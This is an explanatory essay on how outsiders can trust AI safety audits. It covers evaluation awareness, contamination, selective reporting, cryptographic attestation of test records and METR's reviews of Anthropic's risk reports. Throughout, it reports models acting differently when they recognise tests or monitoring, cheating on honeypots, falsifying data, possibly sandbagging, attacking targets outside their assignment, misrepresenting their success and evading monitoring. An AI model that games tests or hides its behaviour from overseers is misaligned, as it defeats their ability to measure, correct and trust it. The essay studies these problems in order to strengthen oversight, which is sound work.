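The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is to ask the model whether a transcript comes from a test. In a 2025 study described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, nine leading models judged 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. But all the models guessed "test"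 too often, and sometimes the question itself led them to suspect a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures only the ability to recognize tests, not a model's tendency to wonder about them unprompted and act on the suspicion.

Testers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers to see whether it mentions being tested, and how often it does varies greatly with the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra mentioned being in an evaluation in 41.1% of Apollo Research's samples, and in 50.6% when it reasoned for as long as its settings allowed. The rate was 9.6% when OpenAI replayed coding tasks from its own staff, and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Because Apollo had only three days for testing and Astra's awareness was high, Apollo did not regard low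 rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

A model can also notice a test without mentioning it. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder because the model had often said that it recognised the tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them at times when it did not say so (quoted in Willison, 2025). Counting such remarks may become less useful, since OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

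Other researchers look for awareness inside the network by training a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale as before. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the signal grew with model size across 15 models. However, a probe might detect a difference in style between two sets of prompts that doesn't affect the model's behavior.

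Anthropic's measure for Mythos 5.2 tries to include the influence of evaluation awareness on the model's behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that signs of evaluation awareness are connected to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached 6, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much, and a reader would need both to correct a safety score. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic over evaluation awareness.

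The third premise is therefore well supported, and not only for American models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that awareness in Chinese models rose within months from almost nothing to near the level of US models.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

One objection to the fourth premise is that a model can recognise a test and still do what it would have done anyway. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested much more often than earlier models did, with "only modest behavioral effects". In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was 57% on the tasks where neither model mentioned a test, so voiced awareness does not seem to explain the improvement.

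A more direct check is to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a honeypot, a test that contains a planted opportunity to cheat. peralice added one sentence telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers a single environment. If the result holds up, auditors cannot assume that awareness of being tested hardly affects a model just because it hardly affected the previous version.

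Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and at similar points in real coding sessions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

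The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a trick. In a follow-up experiment, telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong objective moved their scores substantially in opposite directions. This is compatible with peralice's result, since its added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark measured. Hsu and Arnesen could match test situations to real ones only approximately.

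Anthropic deliberately produced a more extreme case by training a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts that this model still refused to help ordinary users with terrorist plots, but would misbehave in such ways when a prompt said its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

It can be hard to tell whether a model's awareness of being tested has made it look more or less dangerous. In hacking challenges simulated by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Its reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, these results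 are much weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems. But the institute points out that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped their assignments.

Tests of dangerous capabilities raise a further problem, because poor performance on them counts as reassuring. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers whether a model might deliberately underperform, either on instruction or by its own choice.

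A high awareness rate does not prove that a score is biased. But the effect of awareness has differed so much between models and tests that a developer who relies on this objection should measure that effect in the model it plans to release.

### Leaving out the runs that the model recognised

Suppose that the model in the invented example behaves safely whenever it recognises a test, so that all 4 failures occurred in runs it did not recognise. The failure rate among those runs then depends on how many of the 1,000 it recognised:

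| Recognised as tests | Remaining runs | Failure rate among the rest | Result at a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.40% | Pass |
| 300 | 700 | 0.57% | Pass |
| 600 | 400 | 1.00% | At the limit |
| 900 | 100 | 4.00% | Fail |

The 4% is a rough estimate, since only 100 runs remain and the 95% interval is about 1% to 10%. It also assumes that the runs the model recognised as tests would have failed at the same rate if it had not recognised them. If the most tempting situations were also the most artificial, the true rate could be higher. The rate in real use could also be lower, because models sometimes mistake real use for a test. If this model did so in 10% of its real work and behaved safely each time, its failure rate in use would be 3.6%.

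If all 4 failures had instead occurred in runs that the model recognised, the failure rate among the runs it did not recognise would be zero, and the 0.4% would overstate the danger. An outsider therefore needs to know which runs the model recognised and which failed, not just the overall awareness and failure rates.

### Realistic tests and data from use

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's replay takes a past session up to its last step and has the new model continue from there, while another model simulates its tools' responses. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models' awareness of being tested was close to the level in real use in these simulations, but not in traditional tests. For Astra, OpenAI also showed a judge model the simulated and original versions of a session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulation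 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

An outsider could look for figures like these beside any safety score. The figures are limited because the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and a more capable model may notice flaws that Sol misses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Astra's 54,218 replayed tasks also came from OpenAI staff, so OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about use inside the company.

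Auditors who study records of actual use don't need to simulate it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and Transluce's own work. About 2% of the sessions contained severe cases of the agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained severe cases of it evading monitoring. Outsiders can do such work without a developer's cooperation if users share their records, though the users who share may not be representative.

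Such evidence usually comes too late for the release decision, but limited internal use can provide some of it earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a model built for long tasks found failures that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it learned.

A model may also behave differently in real use when there are signs that it is being monitored. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports an experiment on ten mostly older models in which a cue about monitoring changed how often they followed a rule. The average difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models. Records of use by closely monitored staff may therefore not represent use elsewhere.

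### Training or selecting on the score

A developer can also bias a score by using it as a target. If engineers train a model on situations much like those in the audit until the results improve, the model may learn to handle those situations without becoming safer in others.

Choosing the snapshot with the best test result can make a model look safer than it is, even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a developer tests ten snapshots on 1,000 runs each, and every snapshot has a true unsafe rate of exactly 1%. As calculated earlier, each has a 2.9% chance of four or fewer unsafe runs. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one snapshot does this well is 1 − (1 − 0.029)¹⁰, or about 25%. The developer could release that snapshot and accurately report a measured unsafe rate of 0.4% or lower, although it is no safer than the other nine. Testing it again on 1,000 fresh runs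 would usually reveal the problem, since on average 10 would be unsafe.

An outsider could look for held-out tests, which the developer has not used for training or selection. OpenAI built two of Astra's tests after training finished. In one, where a second model had just blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In the other, which tested respect for warnings, Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The timing rules out training on these exact tests but not on similar situations, and outsiders have to trust the developer's account of the timing. In a comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, a reader asks that third parties confirm that Anthropic does not train against alignment tests. An auditor with access to training records could look into this.

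It also helps to test an improvement by a different method from the one used to achieve it. Anthropic had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, as measured by safety benchmarks, and then examined the best method with Petri's multi-turn audits. The model remained safer under Petri, which is better evidence than the benchmark gains alone. But Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls such audits "only proxies for real-world misalignment" and says the company did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

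Developers have less control over tests run by outsiders, but each test still measures only its own scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated at a rate of 4.1% on a benchmark from Gray Swan. On the unfinished benchmark that peralice used, the rates were about 10% and 30%. The first result suggests the two models are equally honest, while the second suggests one cheats about three times as often as the other. Developers may also start to train towards an outside benchmark once it becomes well known.

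Anthropic found in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so inspecting the data would not replace these tests.

Ordinary training may also lead models to reason about how they will be graded. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines such reasoning, which had increased during capability training. OpenAI saw a slight increase while training Astra, and suggests treating tests that provoke this reasoning much like tests whose questions appeared in the model's training data.

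### Test questions in the training data

Contamination can happen unintentionally because developers train models on internet text that may include published test questions. A model may then repeat a suitable answer from memory but behave differently in a new situation. A model that recognizes the questions can also infer that it is being tested. In the 2025 study of 1,000 transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified some benchmarks by name.

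An outsider can check for contamination by comparing results on published questions with results on new ones. Suppose that 800 of the invented example's situations came from a public collection and the developer wrote the other 200 after training. If the model failed on 1 public situation and 3 new ones, the failure rates would be about 0.1% and 1.5%. If every situation were equally likely to produce a failure, at least three of the four failures would fall in the new group only about 3% of the time. The difference would justify investigating but would not prove contamination, because the new situations might simply be harder.

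Private tests reduce the risk of a leak. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses code licensed from businesses, and neither the code nor the solutions are on the public internet. Such material is expensive to collect, and the benchmark has only ten tasks. Its 640 scored runs are repeated attempts at these tasks by eight combinations of model and software, so they add precision but don't cover more kinds of work.

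Secrecy also prevents readers from finding faulty questions like those OpenAI's reviewers found in a public coding benchmark. If the developer hosts the model being tested, the private questions pass through the developer's servers, so the tester needs the developer to agree not to train on them. A tester could publish some questions after each round and replace them with new ones. Readers could then check the quality of the published questions, but scores from different rounds would be comparable only if the new questions were equally hard.

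## Proving that an audit was run as reported

Outsiders usually have to trust a developer's account of which model it tested, how many runs it did and what the transcripts contained. Cryptographic records can replace part of that trust by showing that nobody changed a transcript after the test, or that a particular model produced a particular answer. They don't establish whether the test was worth running, and a developer can still mislead readers by choosing which genuine records to publish.

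### Who could have falsified the record

As one part of their overall independence grade, Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it unnoticed. Each grade detects everything that the grade below it does, and something more:

| Tampering | 0: system's own account | 1: provider's logs | 2: signed, witnessed log | 3: attested run or proof of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
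| The AI agent edits its own record | Missed | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| The operator alters the record afterwards | Missed | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The provider rewrites the log afterwards | Missed | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| The provider invents the record before sealing it | Missed | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Someone breaks the protected hardware | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

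If the developer in the invented example keeps its 1,000 transcripts in an ordinary database, its evidence gets grade 1, because an engineer could change eight verdicts from "unsafe" to "safe" and an outsider could not detect it. The evidence as a whole gets the grade of the weakest record that the conclusion depends on. If the developer ran every test in protected hardware but counted the flags in an ordinary spreadsheet, its evidence for the 0.4% figure would still be grade 1.

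The need for grade 3 is less obvious. None of the four faults in Ghanem and Al-Bander's model requires grade 3 to detect, so grades 2 and 3 gave identical detection rates. When they considered adding a fifth fault, in which the provider invents records before sealing them, only 12 of the 64 possible audits kept a worst-case detection rate above zero. This fault is a serious possibility when a frontier developer keeps its own logs.

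### Hashes, signatures and witnessed logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Changing one character of a transcript produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as the first. Comparing hashes therefore reveals any later edit, as long as the editor couldn't also replace the original hash.

A digital signature shows who signed a file. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. This stops others from forging the developer's records, but the developer can still alter a record and sign the new version.

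An append-only log with an outside witness closes that gap:

1. The developer hashes each transcript.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root.
3. It gives the root to a witness, who records the date and publishes it.
4. Anyone who later receives a transcript can check that it belongs under the root. For 1,000 transcripts, this takes about ten additional hashes and doesn't require seeing the other 999.
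5. When the log grows, a similar check shows that the new root extends the old one without changing earlier entries.

Without the witness, the developer could show different versions of the log to different readers. With the witness, changing eight verdicts after step 3 would produce a mismatch, but changing them before step 1 would not, so the log would contain false records with no sign of tampering.

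The witness's date proves that a file existed by a certain time, but not that it didn't exist earlier. For instance, OpenAI could not prove by publishing hashes that it built two of Astra's tests only after training had finished.

### Running the test in protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an area that the machine's owner cannot look into or change. The chip signs its attestation of the loaded software with a key that nobody can extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to run safety benchmarks without the developer having to reveal its model or the auditor its questions:

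1. The enclave starts up, creates an encryption key and publishes an attestation that contains the key and a hash of the software.
2. The developer and the auditor compare the hash with that of software they have both approved. If it matches, the developer encrypts the model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
3. The enclave runs the test. It then signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
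4. A public log records the statement.

The statement would contain the wrong hash if the developer substituted a safer model, and the developer could not produce the chip's signature for a made-up result.

The prototype tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It ran on ordinary processors and generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the same model on a graphics processor (GPU). Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The paper's introduction gives the overhead over a GPU as 21.7 times, but in the detailed results that figure is for processors without an enclave. Adding the enclave multiplies the cost by another 2.2.

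If each of the 1,000 runs in the invented example used 2,000 tokens, the enclave would take almost 13 days and cost $116, while the GPU would take less than three hours and cost $2.40. For a model of this size, the delay is a bigger obstacle than the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on GPUs to bring the overhead down to about five times. But large models need several GPUs, and in 2025 such an enclave could not span more than one.

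To fit the model into the enclave, they also had to compress it to 4 bits per weight. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. The protocol can attest that a compressed model was made from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. On the toxicity benchmark, the two models had similar scores of 2.4% and 2.6%.

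### Proving the computation itself

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the data. It needs no special hardware. The developer publishes a commitment to its model, a value that ties the developer to one set of weights without disclosing them. Software rewrites the model's calculation as a series of additions and multiplications, with lookup tables for operations that can't be written this way. It then generates a proof that these steps lead from the committed weights and a given input to the stated output.

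*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for using such proofs in audits. In its example, a bank must show an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model. Each proof covers one prediction and shows that the committed model produced the score from an input on an approved list. The framework also allows proofs about data preparation, training and monitoring, but the researchers measured only the proofs for predictions.

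For a model with 110 parameters, generating a proof took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, depending on the software. That is around 100,000 times as long as the prediction itself, which takes 4.7 millionths of a second. Checking the proof took between 0.15 and 0.33 seconds. Generating a proof took 7.8 seconds for both an image model with 415,000 parameters and one with 3.5 million, because the software padded both calculations to the same length. These timings are therefore a poor guide to how long a proof would take for a language model.

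Proving only a random sample of the outputs takes less computation. Suppose the developer had altered eight of the 1,000 transcripts, and the auditor chose 100 from the whole set to be proved after the developer had committed to it. The chance of including at least one altered transcript would be about 57%. When Scaramuzza and colleagues measured the computation needed with sampling, their lowest rate was one in 1,000, on a stream of only 300 inputs. At that rate, one model needed less computation on average than it did to make predictions with no proofs, probably because the sample was empty.

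Another way to speed up verification is to commit to the whole computation and open only small parts of it for inspection. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12 milliseconds. A full proof for Llama-2-7B with zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds. The lightweight method gives a weaker guarantee because it leaves most of the computation unchecked, and it has to reveal the weights in the parts it opens.

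### Language models since November 2026

In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called full proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters computationally prohibitive. In September, *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product, and estimated that their overhead was orders of magnitude too high to be commercially viable. Two open-source systems released in November suggest that these assessments were too pessimistic for audits, though not yet for everyday services.

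One is FlashProve, which Anthropic built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The other comes from the company MoonMath.ai and is the subject of Solberg (2026), in *Sable*. Each ran on a single GPU, though not the same kind:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
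| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Checked by default | One token of the reply | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
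| Time compared with running the model normally | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |

An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). With Sable, proving 1,000 test runs of 4,096 tokens each would take about 26 hours on one GPU and cost $64 at the public prices Solberg uses. A chat service would struggle to handle a fortyfold overhead on every reply, but an auditor could easily pay $64. Many long agent sessions cannot yet be proved because they run well past 16,384 tokens.

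Under FlashProve, a truncated reply passes as a complete one, so a developer could end a transcript just before the model did something unsafe. Sable prevents this because its proof covers the stopping rule, but each proof reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

Both systems prove statements about an integer version of the model, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. Ordinary servers use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can change with the size of the batch. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the most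 likely token of FlashProve's integer model at every position. This is unsurprising because, according to Solberg, that integer model differs from the original at 6.8 to 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. Even at the lower rate, if the differences were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match completely.

If an evaluator tests the ordinary version of a model and then receives proofs about the integer version, the test results and the proofs are about different models. To avoid this, the developer would have to submit the integer version for testing and also serve it to customers. The loss of quality might be acceptable, since Solberg's integer versions of two newer Qwen models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks.

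### Proving a score or a training history

To prove the reported 0.4% flag rate, a developer would need to prove that the model wrote each transcript and that the judge model gave each verdict. Anyone could then count the flags and be certain that the judge had flagged four runs, but the proofs would not show whether it had missed any it should have flagged.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes proving a score directly. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how much probability the model gives to refusals of harmful requests. The auditor reveals the test texts only after the developer has committed to the model's weights. The developer then returns the score with a proof that the committed model produced it. For texts of 512 tokens, the proofs took 41 to 59 seconds with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds with 13 billion. These figures come from timing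 the main operations separately, so a complete proof could take longer. The method works best for scores that a formula can calculate from the model's probabilities. Grading an open-ended conversation would require a judge model inside the proof.

Proofs about training are much less advanced. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a method that combines decision trees. Its proofs show that the developer knows a dataset that produces the committed model under the stated training procedure. For neural networks, the proof would have to cover every training step. Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes per step for a small image model, and consider the approach impractical for language models. An outsider therefore cannot yet get cryptographic proof that a frontier developer kept a set of test questions out of its training data. Even if such proofs become practical, they will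 show only which data went into the model, not whether the data was suitable.

### A genuine record of part of the evidence

A record can be authentic and still cover less than a reader assumes. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe measurements by Certisyn, a verification infrastructure company that had applied their grades to its own records. Certisyn had hashed the content at 3,413 public web addresses, but it had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the reading was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the point at which the company's software stopped. The hashes were correct, but they covered only the beginning of a file, and signing them, lodging them with a witness and producing them in an enclave would not have changed that.

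A record can miss changes if it captures the wrong property. In the same measurements, 294 of the 298 pages whose hash changed between visits kept exactly the same length, so a check that recorded only length would have missed almost 99% of the changed pages.

Raising the evidence grade would have fixed neither problem, because nobody had tampered with anything. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore adopt Certisyn's proposal to attach a declaration of scope to every record that a conclusion depends on. The declaration states whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the auditor left out and why. A record without this declaration can support conclusions only about the part observed.

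Suppose the developer in the invented example had started 1,040 runs. In 25 of them the test environment crashed, and in 15 the judge refused to give a verdict. The report mentions only the 1,000 graded runs. If all 40 missing runs were safe, the flag rate would be 4 in 1,040, or just under 0.4%. If they all deserved a flag, it would be 44 in 1,040, or 4.2%. Readers would see from a declaration of scope that the release decision depends on those 40 runs, but a dishonest developer could leave them out of the declaration as well.

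### Bad tests and discarded runs

Suppose the developer does everything in an enclave, but its 1,000 runs are all single chat questions, although customers will let the model act on their email. Every signature is valid and the evidence gets a 3. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the product of such an audit "well-attested irrelevance". The test lacks validity because it doesn't cover how customers will use the model, and no record of how it ran can correct that.

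A test can also become useless because the developer knows it in advance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a developer could obtain a valid proof of over 99% accuracy for a model that scored below 30% on new samples from the same source. The cryptography worked as intended, because the model did achieve the certified score on the test questions. They judged six of nine published certification schemes to be at least partly vulnerable, three of them because the papers envisage public test data. The remedy is to use test data that is independent of the model and its training data. One way to do this is to have the developer commit to the weights before the auditor picks the questions, as Liang and colleagues require. Each set of questions can be used this way only once, because the developer has then seen it.

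Selective reporting is harder to prevent. A developer can test one model ten times and publish only the best result. For a model with a true unsafe rate of 1.5% and a judge that makes no mistakes, this raises the chance of scoring below the 1% limit from about 7% to about 50%. Each attestation is genuine, and the published one contains no sign of the other nine. The enclave in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype has no permanent storage, so its attestation could not show that a run was the tenth attempt.

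Medical researchers register trials before they start to address a similar problem. An AI developer could file a plan with the log's witness that specifies the model's hash, the judge and its criteria, the number of runs, how flags are counted, the release limit and the acceptable reasons for discarding a run. Each run would get a number in the log before it began and a result when it ended. A reader could then see if the log contained 10,000 runs when the plan called for 1,000, or if run 617 had no result. The plan could count every unexplained gap as a failure, to remove the incentive to abandon runs that are going badly. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the enclave already publishes one attestation before it receives the model and another with the result, so a complete public log would reveal audits that started but never finished.

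Registration would also let critics object to a poor test before anyone knows the score, when the developer has less reason to defend it. But registration covers only what happens in the log. A developer could rehearse the test on its own servers until it found a version of the model or a set of random choices that passed, then register that one. To make rehearsal less useful, the auditor can supply new questions and random seeds after the developer has committed to the model. The developer would then know roughly how likely the model was to pass but not how this test would turn out. Sable already derives its random choices from a number that the client provides.

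### What still rests on trust

Attestation moves trust from the developer to the chip maker. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves or interfere with them, and a stolen signing key would let its holder produce false records that pass every check. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can rely on the maker they trust. This makes results harder to fake but gives attackers more targets, because breaking any one enclave is enough to leak the model or the questions.

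Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this dependence on hardware makers, but they still depend on correct software. Anthropic and its partners used the proof checker Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound. The fast program that most people would use to check proofs has not been verified this way, although it agreed with the slower, verified program on every test. Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

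Even after a valid audit, customers may not get the model that the auditor tested. Scaramuzza and colleagues acknowledge that a company could keep producing proofs about the approved model while running another one in its live service, so the live service has to be checked as well. Schnabl and colleagues' design runs the service in an enclave that rejects any model whose hash differs from that of the audited one, and each reply comes with an attestation that identifies the audit result. FlashProve could provide the same check with a proof for each reply, but Ticong reports that Anthropic has not announced plans to build it into its commercial services.

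A hash of the weights can show that the model matches, but it doesn't cover the standing instructions, tools and filters around the model, all of which affect how safely it behaves. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety filters that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off. Attesting that the right package was present would not have revealed the fault, so they want the record to include the rules in force while the system runs.

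## What outside reviewers found in developers' risk reports

A cryptographic record can show that a developer ran the tests it describes, but a person has to judge whether the tests support the developer's conclusions. That person needs to read the private evidence and question the staff who produced it. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports, starting with a trial run in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk of a catastrophe caused by the company's misaligned models as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR (2025), which found the evidence generally clear and the redactions justified on balance.

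### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage meant actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this might happen, such as planting back doors in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It based its low estimate on four general claims:

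1. Models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own.
2. Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. The model has limited ability to reason in ways people cannot follow and to carry out long plans, so it would struggle to do ambitious harm under the existing security and monitoring.

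METR read Anthropic's full risk report, including five passages redacted from the public version, and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. It also got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR thought that publishing the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving public understanding of the risk, though some information in one of them could be published with little downside.

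In the March version of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Of the 15 claims it rated, METR agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one. It still found significant problems in the reasoning behind seven. Its uncertainty about the third general claim is an important gap, because tests that find no dangerous goals are reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them.

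METR's main doubt was about evaluation awareness. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model to recognise as tests. METR considered the results not very informative without a study of how often the model did so and how its behaviour changed when it did. METR also knew of mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, so there might be more. Its examples of misaligned behaviour included 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks. It found five such runs for Opus 4.5, but had not checked the two models in the same way.

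The other major doubt concerned the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic's main evidence was a staff survey in which none of 16 participants believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. According to the system card, three had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them, but could not tell how much. Readers could have found this discrepancy by comparing the two public documents.

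METR learned of other problems only because it could ask questions. Anthropic had automatically scanned its training environments for any that reward a model for seeking power, and it told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Staff had done a basic review of the unscanned ones, which did not seem more worrying than the rest, and this substantially reduced METR's concern. In the invented example, the 40 ungraded runs were also about 4% of the total, and the danger likewise depended on what those runs contained.

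Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in an experiment that tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model had probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in other experiments. Both reactions make sense, because even a mistake that exaggerates a danger is a sign that checks on the experiments can fail.

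In one group of small tests, Opus 4.6 monitored another copy of itself and had the chance to overlook its bad behaviour. Anthropic saw nothing concerning, but the grading was largely automated, using the older Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 therefore did not grade itself, but two models from one family may still miss the same faults. METR recommended using several different language models for important automated reviews, ideally with people checking their verdicts.

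Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. In the February version of its review, METR identified significant problems with eight claims, compared with seven in the later version. The revisions improved the report, but the later review consequently gives a more favourable picture of Anthropic's original work, so METR (2026) directs readers to the February version. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both versions. To protect confidential information, METR changed only the wording of one minor issue.

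### Checking the conclusion and checking the case for it

METR was more critical of a section in Anthropic's broader February 2026 Risk Report. There, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

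Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as negative. More fundamentally, Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, well before automating it completely.

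In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the section's conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report to go on. It agreed because its own evaluations had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR updated the review to cover changes Anthropic planned to make to the section, but still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

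A reviewer can therefore verify a conclusion, using good evidence from any source, without verifying the developer's case for it. To verify the case, the reviewer has to show that the developer's own evidence and reasoning support the conclusion.

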